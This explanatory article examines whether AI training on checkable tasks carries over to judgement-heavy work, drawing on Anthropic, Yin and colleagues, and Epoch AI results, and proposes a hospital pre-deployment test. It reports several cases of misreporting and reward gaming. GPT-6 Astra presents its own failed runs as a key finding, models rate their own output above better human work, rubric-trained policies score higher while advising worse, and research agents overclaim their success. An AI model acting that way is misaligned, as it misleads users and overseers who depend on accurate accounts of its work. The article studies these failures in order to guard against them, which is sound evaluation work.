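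Anthropic's data also mix open-ended tasks with uncheckable ones. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In Anthropic's example of such a task, Claude found the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Nobody knew the answer beforehand, but anyone could confirm it by changing the setting. Another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, partly by whether the user had to make corrections, so it could count a session as a success because the user had missed a mistake.

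A second test comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended then compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If half of all choices were detours and half were strong, it would prefer the newer model's suggestion about 42% of the time (0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 20). The rise from 51% to 64% is good evidence of improvement, but Anthropic says the result isn't a like-for-like comparison with people.

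Even checkable skills don't always improve together. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the OpenAI model set a record on an index of mathematics tests but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### What carries over in a controlled experiment

To isolate the effects of training, researchers need copies of one model that differ only in how they were trained. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. They varied the prompts and whether the reward came from checking the final answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences. The last two columns show how often a judge model chose the copy's answers over a reference model's on everyday requests.

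| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Everyday requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The carry-over can be expressed as a share of what direct training achieves:

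carry-over = (score after training elsewhere − untrained score) / (score after direct training − untrained score)

Training on checked mathematics achieves 45% of the possible gain on AlpacaEval, calculated as (29.9 − 4.3) / (61.2 − 4.3), and 71% on Arena-Hard. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures are 43% and 59%. By the same measure, the citation judge trained only on computer science achieved 35% of the possible gain in mathematics and 39% in physics.

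In the opposite direction, most of the gain carried over. Training on everyday requests without an answer key improved mathematics performance 93% as much as training on checked answers did, but only 61% as much on harder competition problems.

There is also some evidence that training on checked answers has a lower ceiling. Another team's model, trained on checked answers to 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. By contrast, when Yin and colleagues increased the number of everyday requests from 1,000 to 3,000 and then 5,000, AlpacaEval scores kept rising, from 34.8% to 46.4% and then 61.2%. The larger sets also meant more training steps, so the extra requests may not explain the whole gain.

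Further training on checkable answers can undo earlier progress. Yin and colleagues took the copy trained on everyday requests and trained it on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, while its Arena-Hard score hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1's intermediate stage had a similarly mixed effect on how well the model handled everyday requests.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to a hospital or a law firm. The experiment started from models with no training in conversation, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer requests at all, which commercial models can already do. AI models also did all the judging. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the three copies it compared in the same order but gave much lower scores, including 8.9% on AlpacaEval for checked mathematics and 21.9% for everyday requests.

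### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its employees do. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt without human help.

Epoch graded the results by hand against its own standards. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A program that only checked whether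 the experiment ran could have missed this mistake.

The November round had newer models, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

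That 17-point gap suggests that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a model will do on work like Epoch's. But the leading score had been 65% only six weeks earlier, so if the two rounds are comparable, these skills are not stuck at a low level. Neither round shows why the two models differ. Fable 5.2 may have applied more of what it learned on checkable tasks, or Anthropic may have trained it on similar office work.

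AI systems have improved at freelance work from a much lower starting point. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators judge whether an AI system's work on a real project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% when the index was released to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The newer models also ran with better supporting software, which may account for some of the increase.

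| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's records of successive models | Whether different skills improved over the same period | Whether training on one skill improved another |
| Yin and colleagues' copies of one model | Whether the prompts or the reward made the difference | Whether the effect would be as large in stronger models or professional work |
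| Epoch's hand-graded tasks | How far models fall short of one employer's standard | Which part of their training is responsible |
| The Remote Labor Index | How often AI work matches a professional's | How much of the progress came from training |

### A test before deployment

A hospital can run its own version of the controlled experiment by leaving a whole kind of case, such as every patient with lung disease, out of the training reward. Leaving out random patients wouldn't be enough, because they would resemble the ones in training. The hospital needs to be able to check the excluded cases so that it can measure how well the model does on a kind of case it was never rewarded on.

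The hospital then compares three copies of the model. Suppose the untrained copy correctly diagnoses 50% of lung patients, a copy trained without lung patients 56%, and a copy trained with them 65%. Training without lung patients gives 6 of the 15 points gained by training with them, so the carry-over is 40%. The third copy adds to the cost, but without it the hospital would know only that accuracy rose by 6 points, not how much more it could have risen. If one of the first two copies is right and the other wrong on 30% of patients, the hospital needs about 650 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point difference. Repeating the test with kidney disease would show whether the result is specific to lung disease.

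Treatment advice has no answer key, so specialists have to compare answers. They should see unlabelled advice for the same patient from the trained and untrained copies, in random order. If their true preference for the trained copy is 60%, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Detecting a 55% preference with the same probability takes about 780. Including a physician's advice, also unlabelled, shows whether the better copy is good enough to use.

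A judge model is a poor replacement for the specialists. In Epoch's November tests, models rated their own output above better human work, and the studies of rubric training found that a policy can score higher while giving worse advice.

The specialists should also say whether each answer is acceptable, excellent or dangerous, because a preference shows only which of two answers is better. Success rates depend heavily on the standard used. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which AI models from late 2025 produced "minimally sufficient" work on roughly 65% of tasks, but never had more than a 50% chance of producing "superior" work. Detecting rare dangerous answers takes a large sample. If 1% of answers were dangerous, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

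Specialists can also share a mistake, as physicians once did about beta blockers, so part of the test should compare forecasts with what later happens to patients. For each patient, the copies and the specialists could forecast the probability of readmission within ninety days under the treatment the patient will receive. The hospital would store these forecasts and calculate their Brier scores once the outcomes are known. This tests the expectations behind the advice, though it can't show what another treatment would have done. If specialists preferred the advice of the copy with the worse forecasts, their preference deserves less weight.

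### Does confidence fall when evidence is thin?

A model that is weaker on unfamiliar cases is less dangerous if it is also less confident about them, but it may not be. Even after RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence accurately, that stated confidence was much less reliable on new kinds of question than on familiar ones.

AI agents doing research can be overconfident too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement.

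The hospital can test the model's confidence by removing evidence from patients' files. Suppose the model is right for 85% of patients when it has the heart ultrasound, and its average confidence is 84%. Without the ultrasound, its accuracy falls to 60% but its average confidence falls only to 81%. It is then overconfident by 21 points, and a physician reading its answer would have no warning of this.

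A model might just learn to be less confident when a file is short. To rule this out, the hospital can remove the same amount of irrelevant text, such as a note about parking, and check whether confidence stays the same. The hospital can't compare confidence with accuracy for treatment advice, but it can still use the same edits to test whether confidence responds to relevant evidence.

### Results that should stop deployment

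The hospital should set its limits before anyone sees the results, because people who have seen a bad result will be tempted to excuse it. The limits below are examples. How strict they should be depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

| Result | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Training made the model worse on the held-out kind of case | The test can't rule out a loss of more than 2 points |
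| Specialists prefer the untrained copy | The trained copy wins fewer than half of the blind comparisons |
| Training made dangerous advice more common | Any increase that a second panel confirms |
| Forecasts fail when the outcomes arrive | A worse Brier score than always giving the average readmission rate |
| Confidence ignores missing evidence | It falls by less than half as much as accuracy |
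| The reward and the specialists disagree | The judge model's scores rise while the specialists' ratings fall |

Any one of these should stop the hospital from using the model for treatment advice, even if the others look good. A high average preference, for example, doesn't make up for more dangerous answers. The hospital could still use the model for diagnoses that an ultrasound will soon confirm.

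A carry-over of zero means that training neither helped nor harmed the model on the cases nobody can check, so the decision depends on whether the untrained model was already good enough. The hospital can't cite the model's success at diagnosis as a reason to trust its advice on treatment.

Passing the test justifies a supervised trial with patients, but only for the version tested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The hospital may face the same problem with each new version if its specialists find the remaining mistakes harder to spot.
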